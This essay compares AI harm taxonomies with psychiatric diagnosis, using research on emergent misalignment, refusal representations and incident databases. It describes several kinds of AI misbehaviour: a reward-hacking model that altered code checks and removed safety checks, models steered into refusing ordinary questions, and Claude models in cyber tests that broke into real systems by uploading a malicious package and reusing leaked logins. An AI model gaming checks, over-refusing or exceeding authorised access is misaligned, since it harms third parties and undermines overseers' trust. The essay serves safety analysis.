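Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report evidence on the other side. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The effect of the upvoted answers can't come from their mistakes, since these were the best answers available. It may be the same disruption that Wang and colleagues saw with good human data. The additional effect of the downvoted answers is more relevant. But people downvote answers for being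 rude, flippant or dangerous as well as wrong, so Zhang and colleagues may not have isolated honest error either.

A failure that a model can learn by accident in normal training provides a better test. Developers often reward a model when its code passes automatic checks, and some models learn to cheat by altering the checks. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, one that had learned to cheat this way about 80% of the time and one that had trained on the same tasks under a stricter grader and hardly ever cheated. Neither version gave misaligned answers in the study's main test. But the cheating version more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task.

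The cheating version of o3-mini did not invent more facts about events after its training data ended, but GPT-4o did after fine-tuning on 6,000 made-up examples of similar cheating. A fault in how developers reward code can therefore increase some false claims without producing the villainous persona seen in the earlier experiments. These results link bad code and factual error more closely to each other than to slurs, though Wang and colleagues did not test whether the cheating models insulted anyone.

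## Do models represent the harms separately?

Fine-tuning experiments show which failures change together. Researchers can also record a model's internal activity and check whether a request for a racist post and a request for malware produce different patterns. Similarly, psychiatrists have hoped for decades to find a blood test or brain scan that identifies each of their diagnoses.

### Psychiatry's search for biological tests

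In April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 came out, Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), called the DSM "at best, a dictionary". He thought it was reliable but lacked validity, because its diagnoses, unlike those of AIDS or lymphoma, rested on agreement about symptoms. Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* quotes his announcement that NIMH, the world's largest funder of mental health research, would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories".

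NIMH's alternative was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which it had launched in 2010. According to *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, RDoC is a research framework, not a system for diagnosing patients. It divides broad domains, such as cognitive systems and social processes, into narrower constructs, such as cognitive control. Each construct ranges from normal to abnormal functioning and applies across diagnoses. For example, a researcher might measure how strongly people with depression, schizophrenia or no diagnosis respond to rewards.

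RDoC's approach did become more common in research. Perlis (2025), in *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, classified 8,897 grants from 2003 to 2023, worth $17.7 billion. The share that covered several diagnoses rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year. These grants had more publications than others, but their odds of producing a patent were 63% lower. Patents are a crude measure of practical use, and the comparison can't show that the approach caused these differences.

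Guest, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* that psychiatry has no validated biomarker for routinely diagnosing any broad syndrome defined by symptoms. Patients do differ biologically from healthy people on average, but the differences are small. In one comparison, the median level of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, was 3.1 milligrams per litre in people with schizophrenia and 1.0 in healthy people. Severe sepsis can push it into the hundreds, and depression also raises it slightly. With a medium-sized difference between groups, a test would score a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person only about 64% of the time.

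Alzheimer's disease is an example of success with biomarkers. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026) describes how scans, spinal fluid and blood tests can now detect amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Under the American labels for two Alzheimer's drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, doctors should confirm that a patient has amyloid before starting treatment.

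Psychiatry's failure could mean that its disorders have no simple biological signature, or that researchers have been looking for signatures of the wrong categories. Hummel, Boccuto and colleagues (2026) call the second problem a "catch-22" in *Transdiagnostic Biomarkers of Psychopathology*. Categories based on symptoms are poor guides to biology, but no biological system is ready to replace them. When researchers do find a cause, they may redraw the category. Guest and colleagues note that some patients who seem to have a psychotic disorder are reclassified as having anti-NMDAR encephalitis when doctors find an antibody against a brain receptor.

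AI researchers could fall into the same trap by taking a list of harms and looking for an internal pattern to match each entry.

### Reading a category inside a model

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. In Google's Gemma-2-9B the list has 3,584 numbers, and each layer of the model revises it. To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers record these lists for harmful and harmless prompts and subtract one average from the other:

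v = (average list for harmful prompts) − (average list for harmless prompts)

In a toy model with only two numbers, if harmful prompts averaged (5, 1) and harmless ones averaged (2, 1), subtracting the averages would give the direction (3, 0). A new prompt with a high first number would look harmful. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a prompt's label from the model's numbers.

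To show that a model represents categories of harm separately, a probe has to predict the labels of prompts it wasn't trained on. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used only ten prompts per category to find their directions, and they point out that any linear classifier can perfectly separate so few examples when each is represented by thousands of numbers.

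Even then, a probe's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that probes can already tell harmful from harmless prompts in base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. The later training strengthens the signal for refusal. A model can therefore contain information about harm before it has learned to do much with it.

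Steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activity while it runs, is a better test of whether the model uses a pattern. Researchers also need to try random directions of the same size for comparison, because any large enough disturbance can make a model behave oddly.

### Judging and refusing

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in chat models' activations controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. If every harmful request activated the same direction, a model might not need to tell the harms apart, and "unsafe" would be a real category for the model even if the harms in it had little in common.

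Later work distinguished judging a request harmful from refusing it. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts reflects different things depending on where researchers measure it. It reflects harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and refusal a few tokens later, in the standard text that marks the end of the user's turn.

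Chua and colleagues extracted the harmfulness and refusal directions from Llama-3.1-8B with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. Part of this gap could come from measuring them at different tokens, but they also extracted both directions from the model's replies. In a late layer, each direction from the replies lined up with its counterpart from the prompts, while harmfulness and refusal remained nearly at right angles. They found the same structure in five model families.

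This matters for the correlational studies, since most safety benchmarks measure refusal. Two models could represent the harmfulness of a request equally well but score very differently because one refuses more readily.

### Does each harm have its own signal?

Refusal itself has more than one direction. Khindkar and Povarova describe work by Joad and colleagues (2026), who extracted directions for eleven categories of refusal in two models. Steering along any of them produced refusals at similar rates, but the refusals differed in style.

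Khindkar and Povarova tested this on Gemma-2-9B, which refuses both requests for harmful content and requests to reveal its instructions. The directions for the two kinds of request were about 75 degrees apart. When they added the harmful-content direction to requests about the model's instructions, Gemma still refused, but the frequency of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens. Adding random directions gave at most 2.2. Adding the instruction-request direction to requests for harmful content had a much weaker effect.

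They also strengthened features linked to harmful content while asking Gemma 50 ordinary questions. It refused 8 of them, and in one case it called learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". So what looks like a category of harm inside the model is at least partly a way of phrasing refusals. But the experiments used very few prompts and only one family of models.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for what each harm adds to a general signal of harmfulness. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of eleven categories. The prompts in a pair were closely matched, such as a request for a virus that deletes files and a request for a tool that backs them up. From these they calculated a direction v for each category, and from a mixed set a general direction g, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part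 of v that lies along g:

r = v − (v · g)g

For example, if v is (3, 4) and g is (1, 0), the remainder r is (0, 4). Park and colleagues added each remainder to the model's activity on harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instructions could cause harm. If a category's harmfulness were entirely general, adding its remainder should not change the model's answers.

The remainders for adult content and for the combined category of hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models tested. Those for malware and fraud had little or no effect. The ranking of the categories was very similar across models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. The models therefore seem to represent hateful requests partly through a harm signal specific to that category, and malware requests mostly through a general one.

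That is some evidence for separating offensiveness from other harms, but the remainders were not fully independent of the general signal, since adding most of them at one layer strengthened it in later layers. Their effects on refusal also differed from their effects on judgement. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals 1% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

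### Ten categories and the first layer

In an appendix to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Howard, Su and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to tell ten categories of harm apart. They used 10,583 harmful prompts that already had category labels and tested the probe on 982 others. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random prompt from a category above a random prompt from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate, with an average of 0.937 at the best layer.

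This result could come from differences in the prompts' wording rather than from the model representing the harms separately. The average was already 0.903 after the first of the model's 28 layers, where the improvement over guessing was 92% of the best layer's. One layer can do little to work out what a request means, but it can collect words from the prompt, and prompts about guns, drugs and sex use different words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can identify individual tokens most easily in the earliest layers.

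The readout may therefore separate topics more than harms. Training a readout on ten harmless topics, such as gardening, football and tax returns, would help test this. If it did just as well at the first layer, the result for harms would be weak evidence of how models judge them. Howard and colleagues also trained their readout to reproduce ten existing labels, so it could hardly have shown that the model divides harms into four groups or forty.

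Vocabulary doesn't explain everything. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for self-harm in social media posts worked best 93% to 97% of the way through the layers of four models. Many of the posts the probes missed used metaphors or referred to news and pop culture, so their words alone were a poor guide.

Offensiveness appears to mix cases of both sorts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures the layer at which a signal of harm first appears. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the average was layer 10.8 for hate speech, 11.3 for cyberattacks and 19.4 for social stereotypes. A smaller model, OLMo-2-7B, showed the same pattern. This may be because a slur is often recognisable from a single word, unlike a politely worded stereotype. The late signal for stereotypes may also come from the method, which looked for harm along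 a single direction. Still, these results give no reason to think that models represent slurs and stereotypes as one kind of harm, though harm taxonomies often group them together.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

The ten categories in the readout did not include factual error. The closest evidence comes from models that decline to answer because they don't know. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with refusals for safety reasons in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four similar prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model can't know, and a request for the number of a real private individual, which it shouldn't give out. The other two prompts in each set were similar requests that the model could properly answer.

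They tested three models and a version of each that they had trained to make both sorts of refusal. For each sort, they calculated a direction from the difference between the refused prompts and the matching answerable ones. The cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, or an angle of about 37 to 46 degrees. The models' internal representations of the two sorts of refusal therefore have a good deal in common.

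A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, about as well as it identified new safety refusals. But a probe trained on knowledge refusals had an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals, where guessing would give 0.5. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal, while knowledge refusals rely more on a later check of whether the model can answer. A simpler explanation may be that, because many of the knowledge prompts named something fictional, the probe trained on them learned to detect unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help with a request about a real person.

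The two types of refusal separated sharply only in the last layers, where the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy" and the knowledge direction favoured words such as "presently". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. This fits the finding that category directions change the style of a refusal more than they change whether the model refuses.

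The shared signal could matter to developers, since training against one failure can interfere with training against another. When Son and colleagues trained models first to refuse unsafe requests and then to refuse questions they lacked the knowledge to answer, the models lost general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Reversing the order largely avoided this.

However, the study is about refusal, not false statements. The nurse got a wrong dose because the assistant answered when it should have said it didn't know. A shared signal for refusal is a reason to treat refusal as a real category of behaviour, but the failures that refusal prevents can still have separate causes.

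Most of this research examines how models represent requests, so it misses faults that arise in their answers. The nurse's question and the shopkeeper's request for a login script were both harmless, and a model could represent every harmful request perfectly and still answer both wrongly. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o is more relevant to such faults. Strengthening it increased illegal advice but not factual errors.

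### Diagnoses for models

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) proposes classifying AI faults by their mechanisms, as doctors try to classify diseases. It is part of a larger programme that Jeong calls Model Medicine, which treats a model's behaviour as the product of a "core" (its trained weights) and "shells", which include its instructions and surroundings. M-CARE adds a standard case report with 13 sections, including differential diagnosis, treatment and prognosis.

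Jeong's best argument is that hallucinations with different causes need different remedies. Correcting the training data would help a model that learned errors from it, but not a model whose instructions lead it to answer even when it is unsure.

However, not all five categories name mechanisms. "RLHF performance artifacts" names a cause, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewards a model for seeming competent and agreeable. "Shell-core override pathology" also names one, instructions that override what the model would otherwise do. Like "liver disease", "context and memory conditions" and "core identity and plasticity" identify where a fault arises but not what went wrong. "Stress, methodology, and boundary conditions" looks like a category for faults that didn't fit the other four.

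The evidence is thin, as Jeong acknowledges. The system is based on 20 cases: eight observations of AI agents in use, eight laboratory experiments and four cases from published work. Only one case meets M-CARE's standard for a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. Jeong also derived the categories from these cases, so the same cases can't confirm them.

The controlled experiment tested whether instructions could override a model's usual cooperation in games. On Jeong's index of how strongly instructions changed behaviour, the effect was 0.75 in a game of trust but only 0.10 in chess. This shows that instructions caused the change, but not what happened inside the model. A model that competes when told to compete may also be working as intended, in which case "pathology" is the wrong word.

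Jeong calls the classification a working hypothesis, but names such as "Clarification Aversion Syndrome", for a model that doesn't ask questions when its instructions are ambiguous, may sound like discoveries. Doctors could separate anti-NMDAR encephalitis from other psychoses because they could test for the antibody. M-CARE would need something similar, such as an internal measurement that distinguishes Jeong's two kinds of hallucination and predicts which remedy would work.

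## What records of real incidents show

Public databases contain thousands of reported AI incidents, far more than the 20 cases behind M-CARE, and can show whether categories drawn up in advance fit what happens. Psychiatrists treat heavy use of the leftover diagnosis at the end of a list as a warning sign that the categories fit poorly.

### When "other" is the most common diagnosis

DSM-IV (1994) recognised two specific eating disorders, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa. Patients who were clearly ill but met the criteria for neither received a diagnosis of "eating disorder not otherwise specified". Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, combined four samples of adult outpatients and found that 60% had this diagnosis, 25.5% had bulimia and 14.5% had anorexia. They concluded that there was a problem with the scheme, because its most common diagnosis was the one meant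 for leftover cases.

These patients were about as ill as the others. But researchers had barely studied how to treat them, and in some countries the diagnosis limited their access to treatment or reimbursement.

A large leftover category can mean that the criteria are slightly too strict, so that many patients just miss a named diagnosis. Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues (2007), in *The severity and status of eating disorder NOS*, tested this by applying adjusted criteria to 170 patients, but could reclassify few of the leftover cases. Most seem to have had the usual symptoms in a different combination. Patients also moved between diagnoses over time, so Fairburn and Bohn thought the best long-term solution was a single diagnosis of "eating disorder".

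DSM-5 made smaller changes. It recognised binge eating disorder and no longer required that a woman with anorexia had stopped menstruating. *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5 on the diagnosis* (Caudle, Pang and colleagues, 2015) applied both sets of criteria to the records of 285 patients at a Melbourne clinic. The leftover share fell from 34.7% to 11.2%. Part of this fall came from the researchers' decision to count some patients in the normal weight range as anorexic if they had lost weight rapidly. Another clinic could have called these cases "atypical anorexia", which DSM-5 puts in the leftover category.

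The leftover category is still the largest in *The global prevalence of eating disorders in children and young people* (Faria, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that 4.9% of young people have an eating disorder in that category, 1.1% have bulimia and 0.5% have anorexia. These estimates come from different sets of studies with widely varying results, so only their order means much.

Personality disorders had the same problem. *Prevalence and incidence of personality disorders among children and adolescents* reports that "unspecified" rose from 31.9% to 40.0% of personality disorder diagnoses in Danish services for young people between 2007 and 2017. ICD-11 replaced the types with degrees of severity, a bigger change than DSM-5 made to eating disorders. Mulder (2021), in *ICD-11 Personality Disorders*, explains that the old types were needlessly complex and took little account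 of severity, the main predictor of how patients fared.

### A third of the records fall outside the list

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten main security risks of applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead work on the list, tested it against 6,639 incident records. 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a database of AI harms and controversies. Three language models read each record and either assigned it to one of 20 categories, ten from the 2025 list and ten other candidates, or marked it "out of scope".

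The models put 2,394 records, or 36%, out of scope. At least 2,052 of these must have come from the vulnerability databases, because the harm database supplied only 342 records in total. Most of them therefore can't be real harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools, as Lambros and Wilson describe them. Many were probably ordinary software flaws, since a keyword search had picked up anything that mentioned AI. The large share of out-of-scope records therefore reflects the search more than the list.

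The paper also contradicts itself by saying in one place that its classifier never answered "out of scope". But about 38% of the 1,200 records that a human reviewer checked were out of scope, so a share of roughly a third is plausible.

The models' labels were much more reliable for some categories on the list than for others. When the models labelled a record "prompt injection", meaning an attack through hostile instructions, they were right 93% of the time. For "hidden context exposure", in which an application reveals its concealed instructions, the figure was 31%. Many attackers expose the hidden instructions to write a better injection, so one incident often involves both. The figure was lowest, at 13%, for "vector and embedding weaknesses", which covers attacks on the databases where some applications store text as numbers so they can search it. The models confused this category with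 data tampering.

Three other categories overlap for a different reason. Lambros and Wilson define "misinformation" by its false or misleading output, "weaponized abuse" by an adversary's use of AI as a weapon, and "cross-modal safety bypass" by an attack through images, video or audio. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits all three. Better reviewers would not remove this overlap, because the first category is defined by content, the second by intent and the third by medium. Defining misinformation by its output also puts a deliberate forgery in the same category as the nurse's wrong dose.

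Harm reports are probably harder to sort than security reports. A vulnerability record describes a technical flaw, often with the patch that fixes it, while a news story describes what happened to people and may not mention a flaw. Lambros and Wilson can't tell how much harder harm reports are to sort, because all 323 of their dedicated accuracy checks used security records. On a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, sorting by the same scheme reproduced only 26% of the labels.

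After correcting for sorting errors, they also compared how often each risk occurred with how it was ranked by about 29 practitioners. The agreement was weak, with a weighted kappa of 0.20 and an interval that included zero. Misinformation ranked second in the incidents but thirteenth among the practitioners, while prompt injection ranked twelfth in the incidents but first among the practitioners. The practitioners could still be right, because a risk's importance also depends on attacks that defences have so far prevented.

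### Risks that people list and harms that occur

Misfits can also go unnoticed when a scheme has no leftover category. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected the risks that developers describe when they publish models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. They first sorted these risks into the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues, which include no category for a model that simply works badly. More than 62% of the risks ended up under "representation and toxicity". When they used the MIT domain taxonomy, which has a category for system failures, the closest equivalent to "representation and toxicity" held 44%. Anyone who saw only the first result would have thought that developers worried mostly about offensive and biased output.

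Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with those in the MIT repository, which come from researchers, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
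| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote most about bias and toxicity (44%) and system failures (37%). Together, these two categories made up about half of the incidents. Developers rarely mentioned fraud, perhaps because they were describing a model and not the people who might use it. Researchers wrote more about effects on jobs and the environment. These effects are slow and seldom produce a single event for a newspaper to report, so their low share of incidents is weak evidence that the risks are small.

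The shares are also less exact than they look, because GPT-4o did the sorting and matched the repository's human labels 83% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved malicious use, misinformation or system failures. Rao and colleagues found that many of these were not clear errors, because a risk could reasonably belong to more than one category.

### Does the harm predict the cause?

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) divides incident taxonomies into those that record why something happened and those that record what harm it did. It puts the MIT causal taxonomy and Goals, Methods, and Failures in the first group, and the CSET framework and the MIT domain taxonomy in the second. However, the "malicious actors" heading in the MIT domain taxonomy also describes a cause.

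They see no need to choose between the two groups, because the taxonomies answer different questions. A hospital compensating patients needs to know who was hurt, while an engineer trying to prevent another overdose needs to know why the dose was wrong. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that categories of causes can go out of date. A scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". Categories of harm should last longer, since a broken arm is the same injury regardless of its cause. But categories of harm would be much more useful to engineers if they also predicted the cause.

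*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* classifies 1,331 incidents involving children by harm and by "failure mode", the most direct cause its researchers could identify. Two coders worked independently on most of the incidents. In a sample of 150, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, both below the 0.80 usually required for firm conclusions. For whether to flag a plausible worst case, kappa was 0.58. The coders disagreed most when choosing between a breach of social expectations and a breach of official rules, and between improper and malicious use.

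In 112 incidents, or 8.4%, the reports didn't contain enough information to assign a harm to an individual. The number of incidents that were hard to classify may be higher, because the coders could give each incident only one individual harm, one wider harm and one failure mode. Some categories also duplicated each other. "Anxiety / distress" had no incidents, while "emotional distress" had 36. An incident in which Amazon's Alexa encouraged a child to touch a live electrical outlet is listed as an example of psychological harm, but a toy that gives similar instructions is listed under physical harm.

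The most common failure mode was "violation of contextual norms", which means using a system in a setting where it breaks expectations about safety or suitability for children. If the type of harm predicted the cause, this failure mode should be much more common for some harms than for others. The following shares are calculated from the study's counts.

| Harm | Incidents | With this failure mode | Share |
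|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,331 | 398 | 30% |
| Sexualisation and sexual exploitation | 447 | 138 | 31% |
| Psychological harm | 409 | 117 | 29% |
| Harm to public safety or health | 298 | 85 | 29% |

In the published counts, knowing the type of harm hardly improves a guess about which failure mode caused it. Malicious use was the failure mode in 22% of the sexual cases and 17% of all incidents. Misleadingly humanlike design or overreliance on a system accounted for 12% of psychological harms and 11% of all incidents.

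This is evidence against using broad harm categories to find causes, but it has two weaknesses. When coders disagree about causes, any real link between cause and harm will look weaker than it is. And "violation of contextual norms" is so broad that it may combine several causes, each of which could be linked to a particular harm.

The categories are little better at predicting what would prevent a harm. "Physical and health" harm includes both a robot that knocked a child over in a shopping centre and the suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed a long relationship with a chatbot. Better sensors might address the first. The researchers recommend checking whole conversations, limiting humanlike features and alerting someone when a child mentions self-harm to address the second. A narrower category would not necessarily help. When pupils in a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude pictures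 of classmates, parental controls on the victims' own phones would not have protected them, because the victims had never used the app.

### Break-ins during a test

Several incidents in 2026 involved a false belief, a security breach and, in the developer's judgement, misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had been testing its Claude models' ability to hack. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and models broke into real systems.

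Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its login details, which the model used to get into more of that company's systems. The table shows where this incident could go in schemes described in earlier sections, though the placements are judgement calls.

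| Scheme | Possible place | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use (cyberattack) or malfunction | It was a cyberattack, but nobody intended to attack a real company |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI or human; intentional or unintentional; before deployment | People left the connection open, and the model chose the attack |
| MIT domain taxonomy | System failures, or cyberattacks under malicious actors | The attacker was the model |
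| CSET framework | Violation of privacy, if the database held personal data | This leaves out how the breach happened |
| OWASP candidates | Excessive agency, or supply chain | The model supplied the malicious package itself |

By Khlaaf's definitions, the incident was a safety failure of Claude and a security failure of the company Claude broke into. It doesn't fit either sense of insecurity well, because nobody exploited the model's code or attacked the model.

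Anthropic changed its main classification of the first three incidents within six weeks, although the events had not changed. In July, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means the software around the model. It gave a central role to a factual error, Mythos 5's repeatedly stated belief that it was in a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that reading, added a fourth incident, and attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

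The evidence for the new classification came from experiments. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

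A false belief therefore explains less than it seemed to. It explains even less for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model did believe for a long time that it was in a simulation, and stopped when it realised it was not. But when Anthropic replayed that run, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped by luck.

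These three incidents had similar consequences and involved the same fault in the test environment, but the models needed different corrections. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue, while clues that the internet was real did not stop Mythos 5. Additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, although Anthropic could not find a single root cause for it in training.

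Anthropic thinks that cutting the test environments off from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. The choice of fix depends on how the connection came to be open rather than on the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet. In that test, the testers had deliberately given it access, so correcting a faulty connection would not have helped.

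### What gets into the records

Most public records of AI harm depend on the press. Editors of the AI Incident Database work largely from news reports, and the OECD's monitor, which supplied 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents involving children, also searches the media. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that such sources favour sudden, shocking or legally important events, mostly reported in English. A chatbot's slur can make headlines within hours, but the press may never report a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot, and a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches is usually not reported outside the hospital.

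Different sources can give opposite impressions of which failures are common. Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security made up about 1% of the incidents Rao and colleagues studied, but vulnerability databases supplied 95% of the records in the OWASP test. Neither figure shows how often such failures occur, because nobody knows how many people used the systems without an incident or how many incidents went unreported.

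Definitions also affect the count. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the European Union's definition of a "serious incident" generally requires actual harm. There is also no settled rule for what counts as one incident, and the choice of rule could change every category's share.

Companies that search their own records can find incidents that journalists can't. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching records of 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them. The search missed the fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August when staff were collecting files for an outside investigator.

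## What the categories are used for

A category that matches no real division can still be worth keeping if it is useful. Kendell and Jablensky take this view of most psychiatric diagnoses, though how useful a diagnosis is depends on the setting. On an acute ward, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder helps doctors decide which psychotic patients need long-term medication and which are reacting to stimulant drugs. It may help less in a rehabilitation programme, where staff mainly need to know which patients take their medication and which ones upset other residents.

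Different definitions of one disorder can also suit different purposes. The DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcomes well, largely because patients must already have been ill for some time to meet it. Geneticists do better with a much broader "schizophrenia spectrum", which is more heritable. According to Kendell and Jablensky, several definitions can be useful, but only one can be valid unless they cover nearly the same people.

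They add that a diagnosis is useful mainly if its implications differ from those of similar diagnoses. By this test, "unsafe" is a poor label for an engineer, who can't tell from it whether to correct a fact, filter a word or repair a script. It may be good enough for a manager who only has to decide whether to delay a release.

### Votes, stigma and billing

Values have openly shaped the psychiatric manuals. The first two editions of the DSM listed homosexuality as a disorder. In December 1973, after protests by gay activists and a review of the research, the board of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove it. Opponents forced a referendum of the members, and 58% of those who voted supported the removal. A diagnosis for people distressed by their own homosexuality stayed in the manual until 1987.

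Critics of psychiatry often cite this vote as proof that diagnoses are inventions, since a vote can't settle a question of fact. But if Wakefield is right that a disorder must be harmful, the members were voting at least partly on a question of values.

In ICD-11, the World Health Organization moved "gender incongruence" from the chapter on mental disorders to a new chapter on sexual health. It wanted to reduce stigma, but deleting the diagnosis could have left people without access to treatment, since health systems often require a code. Moving the diagnosis could serve that aim and preserve access, and it didn't require finding a new natural boundary.

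Categories also affect what insurers pay for. American doctors bill insurers with ICD codes, but insurers also rely on the DSM's descriptions and criteria, as Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*. They give the example of Rett syndrome, a developmental disorder that the DSM used to list alongside autism. After geneticists found its cause, the DSM-5 committee removed it from the manual, and some American insurers stopped paying to treat its psychiatric symptoms. Supporters of the removal had said they wanted better treatment for these patients, according to The Transmitter's *Reclassification of Rett syndrome diagnosis stirs concerns*. Patients lost this coverage even though the category had a firmer scientific basis than most in the manual.

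Even diagnostic thresholds can reflect convenience. In Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab recalls how Robert Spitzer explained why a diagnosis of depression requires five symptoms: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." Aftab also reports that the committee required bereaved adults to wait twelve months for a diagnosis of prolonged grief, longer than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash.

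### The plan for the next DSM

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) published five papers on the future of its diagnostic manual, the DSM. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a four-part assessment. A clinician would record the patient's circumstances and how well they function, any relevant biological findings, one or more diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across diagnoses, such as anxiety. The diagnosis could be as broad as "psychosis" if the clinician didn't know enough to be more specific.

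The planning committee does not claim that its categories are natural kinds. María Oquendo, the committee's chair, and her colleagues call the criticism valid, but reply that the real boundaries may still be undiscovered and that clinicians need something to work with in the meantime. In *The Future of the DSM*, an American Psychiatric Association podcast, Oquendo defends yes-or-no diagnoses on the practical ground that a doctor has to decide whether a patient has a disorder before choosing a treatment. To discourage people from treating the categories as real things, the committee would update the manual often, probably every year, and give more weight to symptoms that cross diagnostic boundaries. It also proposes changing "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific", which would keep the initials DSM.

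Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo reject this approach in Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026). They say the research criteria before DSM-III contained 14 valid diagnoses and DSM-III expanded the list to 292, so 278 (95%) were invalid. They compare a manual with reliable but false definitions to a false dictionary, which misleads its users. Their proposals include ranking diagnoses by the evidence for them and abolishing the DSM, since insurers could use ICD codes alone.

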